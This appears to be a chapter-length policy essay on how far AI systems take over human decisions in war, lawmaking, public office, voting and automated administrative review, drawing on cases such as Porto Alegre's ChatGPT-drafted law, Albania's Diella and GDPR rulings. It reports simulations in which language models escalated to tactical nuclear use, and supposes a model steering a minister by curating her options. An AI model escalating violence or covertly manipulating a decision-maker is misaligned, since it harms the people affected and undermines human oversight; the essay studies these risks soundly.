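Nuclear launch at least has rules about the role of humans, but most decisions to go to war have no rules that address machines. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the UN Charter allows states to use force in self-defence, but their drafters were dividing power among people and governments. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) criticise research and diplomacy for concentrating on how armies use AI once a war has begun and neglecting its role in starting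 one.

Erskine and Miller describe two ways this could happen. In automated self-defence, a machine's response starts the fighting, for example when two countries' underwater drones clash or software retaliates against a cyberattack. Requiring parliament to approve a war offers little protection, because nobody asks parliament before the drones fire. With decision support, leaders still choose, but AI predicts what the enemy will do or recommends a response. Erskine and Miller report that a security consultancy and contractors working with US special forces have already tested systems that predict attacks. They expect leaders to defer to such systems, partly because fluent language models seem to reason like people, and to blame the systems when a war goes badly.

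Experiments give some reason to worry about the advice language models would offer. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is when a president would be most likely to want help.

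These results do not show what the same models would recommend to a real government. The models were playing a game whose rules offered nuclear options, nobody could die, and no human leaders could reject a proposal. The companies have since released stronger models. Still, the results show that a government should not assume a model will be cautious about nuclear weapons just because people usually are.

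Advice about starting a war is also unusually hard to test against events. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) gives the example of a pre-emptive strike based on an AI system's analysis of enemy troop movements. If the system predicts an attack and the government strikes first, nobody can find out whether the troops would have attacked. Bail researchers can at least learn from what happens when judges release people, but wars are too few and too different from one another for a similar comparison.

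The law does not resolve the problem either. Amoroso and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether a state's sincere but mistaken belief that it is under attack can justify the use of force (putative self-defence). If it can, a government could defend a mistaken war by citing the confidence level its software reported.

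## Legislation, voting and public office

The drafters who gave the US Congress the power to declare war assumed that its members would be human. Constitutions rest on the same assumption about almost everyone who makes laws, votes or holds office. The US Constitution sets a minimum age and period of citizenship for any "Person" in the House of Representatives, and its Twenty-sixth Amendment protects the votes of "citizens" aged 18 or older. Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible for parliament to become a minister. These texts do not mention machines, but a program cannot qualify because it has no age or nationality.

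Even where companies have a say in elections, people cast the votes. Businesses in the City of London, the capital's financial district, may appoint people to vote in local elections, and the number they may appoint depends on the size of their workforce.

Like most reservations, these rules settle who may act but not how much of the thinking that person has to do.

### Writing a law and deciding what it requires

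Making a law involves deciding what it should require, drafting the text, and having a body with the legal power enact it. Constitutions generally reserve only enactment and the right to introduce a bill. Politicians have long left drafting to staff lawyers and lobbyists. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today* and two partners found that, over eight years, US state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills largely copied from outside groups' model texts, and that more than 2,100 of them became law.

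The second act is the hardest to locate, because whoever drafts a text also settles some of its content. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the water department from charging property owners for a new meter when somebody steals the old one. His request ran to 289 characters, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). The city council, Câmara de Vereadores de Porto Alegre, has published the request, the chatbot's draft and the staff's revision. The request contained one policy, and the draft added three more:

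- The department must replace a stolen meter within 30 days.
- If it misses that deadline, it may not charge for water for the time without a meter.
- It may still charge for the new meter if the owner negligently failed to protect the old one.

Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023), the enacted text, includes all three. The third narrows the protection that Rosário had asked for. Council staff tidied the language, cut an article that let the department issue further rules, and replaced "property owner" with "user of the service", which seems to extend the law to tenants.

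The Independent reports that Rosário presented the bill to his 35 colleagues, who passed it unanimously. He revealed its origin only after the mayor had signed it. According to To Vima's *The city that's trying to replace politicians with computers*, he had chosen a dull subject so that the bill would pass easily. The council's president called the precedent dangerous but conceded that no rule forbade it.

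Rosário argued in his defence that councillors often copy laws from other cities and that ChatGPT does much the same. This is partly fair, but a law copied from another city has usually been tried there, and somebody chose its terms. Nothing in the council's record suggests that anyone asked whether 30 days was realistic for Porto Alegre's water department. The councillors could still have read the whole bill in two minutes and changed the deadline. It is therefore reasonable to say that they decided its content by voting for it, though that would be much harder to say of a 900-page budget.

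The United Arab Emirates plans to give AI a larger part in deciding what laws say. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) describes the country's April 2025 announcement that AI would help write new laws and revise old ones under a new cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office. The system is supposed to link laws with court rulings and public services, track their effects in real time and recommend changes. The government estimates that this could speed up lawmaking by up to 70%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the white paper puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law" and promises human oversight.

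Deciding which laws need to change is a political choice, even if officials approve every amendment. It is too early to tell how the UAE will handle this. In November 2026 the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government was still developing the system, according to the newspaper Al Bayan. The Cabinet has also had an AI adviser since September, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026).

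A UAE decree-law of December 2026 bars AI from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities and requires humans to review its decisions and recommendations, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026). Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues federal decree-law regulating use of AI in government entities* (2026) reports that the decree covers federal entities, which presumably include the office building the lawmaking system. But Emirati voters elect only half of the Federal National Council, whose role is mostly advisory, so human review keeps decisions with rulers and officials whom voters cannot remove.

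In the United States, agencies write many of the rules that people must follow. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told staff that he wanted "good enough" rules, not perfect ones. Agencies must still publish most proposed rules, consider public comments and explain their choices, and courts can strike down arbitrary rules. These requirements apply to an agency's reasons regardless of who wrote them. Agencies have no general duty to disclose which passages software drafted, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the department has carried out its plan.

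| Case | Drafting | Deciding the content | Enacting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre | ChatGPT, then council staff | Councillor set the aim, ChatGPT added terms, council accepted them | Council and mayor | Law since November 2023 |
| United Arab Emirates | AI and officials | AI recommends changes, officials review them | Cabinet and rulers | Still in development in November 2026 |
| US Department of Transportation | Gemini and staff | Officials, after public comment | The department | Plan reported in January 2026; later use hard to trace |

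### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on Albania's public-services website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet member in charge of public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The president's decrees made Rama responsible for Diella. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* recounts that it therefore used his speaking time when it first addressed parliament.

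Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without any basis in law. On October 8, 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. Its announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints in full, starts with a strong principle, that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It then explains why the court could not use any of its three possible powers of review:

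- It can review general rules, but these clauses affected only the prime minister.
- It can settle disputes between state bodies, but the members of parliament were not a party to one and had suffered no direct harm.
- It can check whether an official is eligible, but Diella was not an official.

The full reasons, published in November, expand on the last point. The court found that Diella is a program without legal capacity, so the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it (quoted in Zëri, *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*, 2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck the clauses down.

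Oddly, the court could have reviewed the appointment of a foreigner or a 16-year-old under the eligibility rules, but those rules did not apply to a program because it is even further from qualifying. The majority was probably right that Diella holds no office, and a title alone takes no power from anyone. But the ruling leaves to later cases the problem of an official who signs whatever contract award the software proposes. A losing bidder could cite the court's principle, but would then have to prove that the official had not really decided.

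It is unclear whether Diella has awarded any contract. The economy minister has said the government aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government notice. In November 2026 Rama still described procurement run entirely by AI as a goal, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*. Less than a week later he said everything passes through Diella, according to Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* (2026).

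### A candidate who promises to obey

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. He promised to let VIC, a chatbot he had built on ChatGPT, make the decisions while he did the parts of the job that needed a person. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified elector can run for office, and that a chatbot is not one. Local officials let Miller run under his own name, and he won about 3% of the vote in the primary.

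Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying personhood to AI, as well as to animals and natural features such as lakes. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI from serving as a company director or manager. These laws would stop a program from holding rights of its own, but they would not have stopped Miller, because he is a person and would have signed every document himself.

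Eligibility rules govern who may hold an office but seldom cover the holder's reasons for a decision. Some constitutions protect legislators' independence. Under Article 38 of the German Basic Law, members of parliament are not bound by instructions, and Article 27 of the French constitution voids any binding mandate. So nobody could force a French deputy to keep a promise to obey an AI, but the deputy could still choose to keep it in every vote, just as most deputies follow their party. Anyone proposing to ban this would have to explain why obeying software is worse than obeying a party whip, and investigators would have to prove why the deputy voted that way.

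The law protects human decision-making a little more when officials use executive powers. English courts can annul a decision if the official with the legal power to make it simply let someone else decide. In 1970 a court annulled the decision of a housing minister who had refused permission for a gravel pit because the agriculture minister objected. An English mayor who announced that a chatbot would settle every planning application would invite the same challenge, but the decisions of a mayor who quietly followed its advice and gave sensible reasons would probably stand.

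A company would control Miller's adviser, which is a better objection to his plan than his lack of independence. OpenAI shut down his first version of VIC during the campaign for breaking its rules on political use. A supplier could do the same to a sitting mayor's adviser, or change the city's policies by updating the model, and voters could not remove the supplier.

### If a cousin can vote for me

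Personal suffrage is the principle that voters must cast their own votes. Germany's Federal Elections Act applies it strictly. The Act forbids voting through a representative, and anyone who helps a voter with a disability may give only technical help in expressing a choice the voter has already made. Britain, France and the Netherlands allow proxy voting. If another person may cast a vote on the voter's instructions, it seems arbitrary to forbid software to do so.

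When a voter has already picked a candidate, a person who casts the ballot for them is only a messenger, and software can fill the same role. Estonians have been able to vote online since 2005, and they cast just over half of their votes that way in the 2023 parliamentary election. The usual objections to online voting concern hacking and secrecy rather than who decides.

The harder case is telling a cousin who votes as my proxy to choose whoever seems best. Countries that allow proxies can't prevent this, since the secret ballot stops anyone from checking what the cousin was told or did. They tolerate this transfer of the decision but limit it. A Dutch proxy may act for at most two other people, and a British one for four. The proxy must also be entitled to vote, so the decision stays with a member of the electorate who has to live with the result.

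Software fails both conditions, and the limit on numbers matters because a shared delegate can make the same mistake for many voters. Suppose 10 million people vote and 1 million of them use the same AI delegate, which misjudges what 10% of its users want. If all its mistakes favour one of two candidates, 100,000 votes switch to that candidate and the margin shifts by 200,000, or 2% of the total. If each of those users relied on a different cousin instead, and the cousins made mistakes just as often but independently, most of the errors would cancel out in an evenly split electorate and the margin would typically shift by about 600 votes. Whoever controls the AI delegate could also shift the margin on purpose.

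### Software that predicts a vote

In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a software agent that could vote on bills for them, an idea he called "augmented democracy". He thought that people lack the time to follow hundreds of bills, so they hand the work to politicians who represent them crudely. Citizens would give the agent information about themselves, such as what they read and how they answer questions, and it would predict how they would vote on each bill. They could let it vote automatically or have it check with them first, and they could choose among competing algorithms.

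Hidalgo later tested part of the idea with Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024), using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Participants compared policies from the programmes of the two main candidates. The researchers trained language models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. An early version of the paper reported 69–76% accuracy for individuals, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models were also more accurate than a simple rule which assumed that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their side of politics. They predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated participants more accurately, so a parliament of such delegates would represent some citizens more faithfully than others.

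Language models can sometimes predict a person's vote for a candidate. For *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real American survey respondents, and its predictions matched their reported presidential votes in well over 80% of cases. The descriptions included party allegiance, which is usually enough to predict a vote in a two-party race. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, Leah von der Heyde and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 predicted individual votes poorly in Germany, which has more parties, and leaned towards the Greens and the Left.

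These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, especially with more information about each person. They still have to learn from what people thought before. Campaigns try to change voters' minds, and past data are worst at predicting the voters who change their minds during a campaign.

### A vote as an act

Better predictions would not answer the main argument against AI delegates, which builds on the idea that authority comes from persons:

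1. An election gives somebody the right to govern, as well as measuring what people want.
2. People give that right by doing something, much as they take on a duty by signing a contract.
3. A correct prediction that I would sign a contract does not bind me to it.
4. So a correct prediction of my vote is not yet a vote.

The natural reply is that a voter could authorise the delegate in advance, as a client can authorise a lawyer to sign a contract, so choosing the delegate would be the voter's own act. Voters already do something similar when they elect a representative who will decide on bills they have never heard of. This reply is good, and it shows that the argument rules out only votes that software casts for people who never asked it to. For people who did ask, only the practical objections about scale, control and unequal accuracy remain. A representative also argues in public and can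 lose the next election, whereas a million private delegates would vote without debating one another.

Supporters of delegates can also point out that real voting falls short of the ideal. About 64% of eligible Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, and about 46% in the 2022 midterms. In a 2024 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, roughly a third of US adults could not name all three branches of government. If poor and young people vote less, election results already misrepresent the public, and delegates might correct that.

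But there are ways to address low turnout without having a program vote for absent citizens. Australia requires people to vote, and about 90% of registered voters do. People who lack knowledge can use tools such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which compares their answers on a few dozen issues with the parties' positions and leaves the voting to them. Governments could also publish forecasts of how absent citizens would have voted, without counting them as votes. Parliament would learn what those people probably want, and no program would vote for anyone who had stayed home on purpose.

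## When a recommendation becomes the decision

Most laws that reserve decisions for people require only that a person formally make the decision, so a mayor could comply by signing whatever orders a chatbot suggests. Under data protection law, courts and regulators have had to examine what the person contributes. The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a company can try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve the computer's output.

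### The word "solely"

Taken literally, the word "solely" makes Article 22 of the GDPR easy to avoid. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), once defined a solely automated process in *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* as one that "excludes any human influence on the outcome". Under that definition, a clerk who stopped one result in a thousand might take the whole process outside the rule. The EU's data protection authorities had tried to prevent this with guidelines saying that nobody can escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement".

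The EU Court of Justice first interpreted the article in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

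The Court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". If scoring did not count as a decision, nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it, so scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions covers it.

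Because the Court treated the score as the decision, it did not need to examine whether the bank's employees had approved refusals without thinking. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the score becomes the decision. Its argument about the gap in protection also relied on there being three parties. When one organisation both runs the system and employs the reviewer, a court has to look more closely at the reviewer.

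### Uber's team in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had done this eight months earlier. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to see the data behind the decisions. Uber replied that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. A lower court had accepted that explanation in 2021, in a judgment that depended on the word "solely", according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

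The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody had spoken to the drivers, and that the court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a first warning and then deciding what to do. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court treated the decisions as solely automated for three of the four drivers. The ruling is useful because the court expected the company to show what its reviewers did, whereas after *Loomis* a defendant has to accept the judge's word that a risk score made no difference.

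On the same day, the court ruled on information requests from drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola calculated how likely each driver was to commit fraud. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the court required both companies to disclose the main factors behind such automated decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Under its reading of the GDPR, there is no right to an explanation of the algorithm if a person makes the final decision, even with crucial help from the algorithm. Metikoš prefers the Austrian regulator's broader reading. The final version of the AI Act partly fills the gap by providing for explanations of decisions based on certain high-risk systems.

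In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the fine to the "complete absence of human intervention" in suspending drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber plans to appeal. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations. The size of the fine gives companies a strong reason to add a reviewer, but the case does little to clarify how much the reviewer must do.

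### What regulators now expect

British law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In March 2026 the regulator published a draft interpretation, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this draft, the reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system and its limits, and consider the relevant data. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and it must happen in every case, because with spot checks no human reviews some people's decisions. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement in the decisions it makes.

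Many employers would apparently fail this standard. They described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

Britain has also made the definition matter less by mostly replacing the old prohibition with a right to challenge automated decisions. The European Commission proposed moving Article 22 in a similar direction. But a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed on their position in October, Rudl reported in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

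### Five tests

These rulings and guidelines concern personal data, but judges, commanders and ministers raise the same problem. Five tests help to show whether a person is deciding:

- Influence: if the person had reached a different view of this case, the outcome would have been different.
- Information: the person has relevant information about the case that did not come from the system.
- Time: the person has as long as a competent decider would need to find a serious mistake in the recommendation.
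- Reasons: the person can justify the outcome without relying on the fact that the system recommended it.
- Options: the person drew up the list of possible outcomes, or could realistically have added to it.

The influence test is the easiest to pass, since a reviewer needs only a working "reject" button. Some reviewers still fail it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a manager who receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee. The manager sees at once that the warning concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to correct the system.

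The same document gives examples that fit the other tests. A reviewer may know that a warehouse worker clocked in late because of a dentist's appointment, information the algorithm lacks. The authority sets no minimum time for a review, since the time needed depends on the decision, but it cites research on content moderators who had only a few seconds for each post. An interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership may struggle to defend that impression against an algorithm's score of 9. A yes-or-no screen may replace a process in which an official could work out a tailored solution.

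The ICO requires the person to understand the machine, but none of the tests directly measures this. Understanding matters mainly because it saves time. According to the Dutch authority, a reviewer who doesn't know how the algorithm works would essentially have to redo the whole assessment.

### Four deciders

The four cases below are imaginary. A judge receives 100 draft rulings a day, each with the full case file, and may rewrite any of them. In an eight-hour day she has less than five minutes for each.

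A commander sees one building that a targeting system has labelled a command post and none of the buildings that the system rejected. He has an hour to decide, but every image and intercepted message he can consult has passed through the same system.

A minister has to cut hospital spending. A model writes three plans, and she spends a month discussing them with doctors and her own economists before choosing one. By then, the budget deadline leaves no time to write a fourth.

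Another judge works without AI. A research group has trained a model on her past rulings. The model correctly predicts 98 of her next 100 rulings, but she never sees the predictions.

| Decider | Influence | Information | Time | Reasons | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 100 drafts | Yes | Yes, in the files | No | Rarely | Yes, in law |
| Commander with one target | Yes | No | Yes | Only by trusting the system | No |
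| Minister with three plans | Yes, among the three | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictable judge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the law |

The first judge passes the information test but fails the time test, because she has what she needs to find a mistake but not the time to look for it. The commander has the opposite problem. He could study the building all afternoon and still be unable to tell whether the label is right. Guaranteeing every reviewer an hour would help the judge but do almost nothing for the commander, who needs an independent source of information, such as the ground radar Petrov had.

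The first judge may also decide some cases and not others. If she reads five drafts closely and signs the other 95, she has decided five cases. Under the standard the ICO proposes for companies, the other 95 would count as automated. The answer changes if the drafts apply a formula she worked out herself, as the Stuttgart judges did for diesel cars, because she then has her own reasons for each result and needs much less time per file.

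The minister passes every test but the last. She arguably chose the plan, since she can defend it in parliament and answer for it at the next election. But suppose that ten plans were feasible, and the model offered her only the ones she would have ranked fourth, eighth and ninth. Whoever drew up that list would have settled the result, because she would pick the fourth, after careful thought and for good reasons, and never learn about the three she would have preferred.

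Failing the options test should not be enough to show that a person hasn't decided. Voters choose among candidates nominated by parties, and civil courts can usually award only what a litigant has asked for. A failure is better treated as a reason to find out who drew up the list of options and whether anyone could have changed it. In the minister's case, requiring plans to arrive early enough for her to ask for others would fix much of the problem.

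Agreement alone is weak evidence that a person is deferring to a model. A model matches 98% of the predictable judge's rulings, but she would have ruled the same way without it. The bank's refusals in SCHUFA are harder to interpret, because loan officers might have obeyed the score, or low scores might usually have gone to people whom any careful officer would have refused. The Court relied on both the high rate of refusals and the fact that the lender drew on the score. The ICO took a similar approach in 2019. According to Data Protection Report (2019), it warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system *and* cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

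To tell whether reviewers independently agree with a system or just follow it, an organisation can have them decide some cases before they see the recommendation. Suppose two officers each agree with a system in 98% of cases when they can see its output. Without it, the first still reaches the same result in 97% of similar cases, but the second does so in only 70%. The first officer mostly reaches the same results independently, while the second is probably following the system. The Dutch authority suggests a version of this comparison. It also proposes mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not flag, so that reviewers cannot assume that every case they see is suspicious.

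Prediction and list-making are more troubling when one model does both. If a model could predict the minister as well as the other model predicts the judge, it could choose three plans that would lead her to the one it rated highest. She would still pass the influence, information, time and reasons tests, and the way she approved the plan would not reveal the steering.

### Ministers already sign what their staff write

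One objection is that senior officials would often fail these tests without any AI. A minister may sign dozens of letters in an evening, all drafted by civil servants who chose the facts and the options. English courts have accepted since the *Carltona* case of 1943 that officials may generally take decisions in a minister's name. If ministers can rely on civil servants they don't know, it seems unfair to demand more of them when a model writes the draft.

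A minister who approves a recommendation without reading it has not considered the case, whoever wrote the recommendation. If a civil servant wrote it, at least one person has considered the case, but if a model wrote it, nobody has. A rule that requires only that some human decide may therefore be satisfied when a civil servant wrote the recommendation and broken when a model did, even though the minister signs both. The difference matters less if a rule names a particular person, such as the judge assigned to a case, because neither a clerk nor a model may take that judge's place.

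Staff can also tell a superior what the draft leaves out. A civil servant who thinks a policy is cruel may say so informally, and the minister can learn over the years whose optimism to discount. Models can raise objections too, and some are probably better at it than a nervous junior official. But they do so only if the minister asks or someone has set them up to.

The same AI model can advise everyone, which has no real equivalent among human staff. Suppose that trial judges' clerks produce ten wrong drafts in every 100 cases and the judges sign them all. The losing parties appeal, and the appeal judges' clerks miss one mistake in ten. If the clerks make their mistakes independently, one wrong ruling remains. If both courts rely on the same model and it processes the file the same way both times, nearly all ten could remain. Each judge might pass the same tests as before, but the appeal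 would no longer be much of a check on the trial.

Something similar could happen to the minister's three plans. The finance ministry, the opposition and a newspaper might each ask the same model how to cut hospital spending and get much the same list. If an option were left off that list, the people who would normally complain about the omission would not have seen the option either.

Human advisers are not fully independent either. Many attended the same few universities, and clerks copy one another's templates. A shared model's errors can also be easier to correct than scattered human mistakes, because once somebody finds one, the developer can fix it for every court at once. But people are less likely to find an error if everyone who checks the work consults the model that produced it. Courts and ministries could reduce this risk by giving reviewers a different model from the one that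 wrote the draft, though models trained on similar data may share mistakes. It would be safer to have some reviewers work without AI, even if they are slower and make more mistakes.

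## How far officials follow recommendations

Few agencies publish how long their reviewers spend on a case, but some count how often staff change what the computer proposed, and these counts tend to be very low. Critics cite them as proof that the human decision has become a formality, but careful staff would also make few changes if the tool were good.

### Job centres, police stations and an insurer

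Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed the person at a computer, the program scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total determined the profile. People in the third profile could apply for very little help. Clerks could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in only about 0.6% of cases.

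In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the program useless for their daily work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Even clerks who were critical of it seldom overruled it. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to study why. They point to electronic surveillance, management and working conditions, among other things. They also found that clerks worked around the program without openly correcting it. GISWatch reports that some adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person, while others let the computer decide.

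A clerk who knows which answers lead to the second profile can enter those answers, and the statistics will count the recommendation as accepted. The 0.6% therefore measures only open disagreement and probably understates how much the clerks decided. The government dropped the program in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind it.

Spanish police use the VioGén system when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner. In the version introduced in 2019, officers filled in 35 risk indicators, and the system added up the weighted answers to produce a risk level, which determined how much protection she got. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers kept the system's risk level in 95% of cases, but this figure comes from research published in 2014, before the 2019 version.

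Spanish officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture, but they may not lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high has to keep it, so the 95% includes some scores that officers accepted reluctantly. The protocol in force since June 2025, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), keeps this rule. Officers also use judgment earlier, when they decide whether a man's jealousy counts as extreme, and an override rate does not measure that either.

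In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). In hindsight, an officer should have overridden the score, but usually no further report follows a low score. In a 2016 study of 407 cases by López-Ossorio and colleagues, police recorded a new complaint within three months in only 3 of the 211 that VioGén had put at the lowest level.

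High agreement and high accuracy are weak evidence that officers would notice the next dangerous case, because new complaints were rare. The whole sample had only 20, so an officer who ignored VioGén and told every woman that she was safe would have been right 95% of the time but missed all 20. VioGén gave a higher level to 17 of the 20, and also to 179 women whose partners were not reported again.

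The evidence about Cigna, an American health insurer, concerns how long doctors spent on each decision rather than how often they agreed with the recommendation. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the decision is reserved for a human at a private company. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that a Cigna program compared each test or treatment with a list of approved diagnoses and flagged mismatches, and that doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

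Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was designed to speed up payment. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files. If so, the 1.2 seconds is much stronger evidence than any override rate, because nobody can assess a medical file in that time, however good the program is.

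Medical need depends on the patient, so even though doctors wrote the list, using it is different from applying a fixed tariff that officials have approved. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a man's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no previous record of a deficiency, but an outside reviewer eventually found the test necessary.

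Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In a letter quoted by ProPublica, a member of Congress told the company that about 80% of a different group of its denials, for treatment that needed advance approval, were overturned. That figure can't be applied directly to Cigna's other denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to contest a refusal.

In January 2026 the US government began testing technology-assisted approval of certain treatments in six states under Medicare, its insurance programme mainly for older people. Licensed clinicians must make any final decision to refuse approval, but the companies running the scheme earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a reason to hurry those clinicians.

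Overrides are harder to count when a language model drafts the decision. In 2024 Nevada hired Google to build a system that drafts rulings on unemployment benefits from transcripts of appeal hearings, for a human referee to review. A referee might rewrite half the draft without changing the result, or reverse the result by changing one word. To get a useful count of overrides, an agency would have to record changes to the outcome separately from changes to the text.

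### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two benefit offices with different tools and staff each receive 1,000 recommendations and change 20 of them. Both have an override rate of 2%.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong ones that staff changed | 18 | 10 |
| Right ones that staff changed | 2 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 150 |

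The North office has an accurate tool and alert staff, while the South office has a poor tool and staff who introduce as many errors as they remove. Normally nobody could fill in this table, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong.

An auditor could test how well officials catch wrong recommendations by planting some. If the auditor adds 50 to each office's work, and staff catch them at the same rate as real errors, the North office will correct about 45 and the South office about 3. The auditor should also include recommendations known to be right, because an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

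A second method is to hide the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, as the bail trial in Dane County did, and compare the decisions with those made when officials could see it. This measures how much the recommendation changes decisions, but not whether it improves them. A third is to give comparable officials the same file with different recommendations. If their decisions follow the recommendations, the file itself has little influence on them.

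In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a computer fault caused some scores to be miscalculated, so researchers could study how staff responded to errors without planting any themselves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information, including the call itself, so the finding is weak evidence that reviewers who see only the machine's output would also catch its errors.

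### Experiments with professionals

In experiments, experts often accept bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct category for about 80% of the scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, so even their review was not a reliable safeguard.

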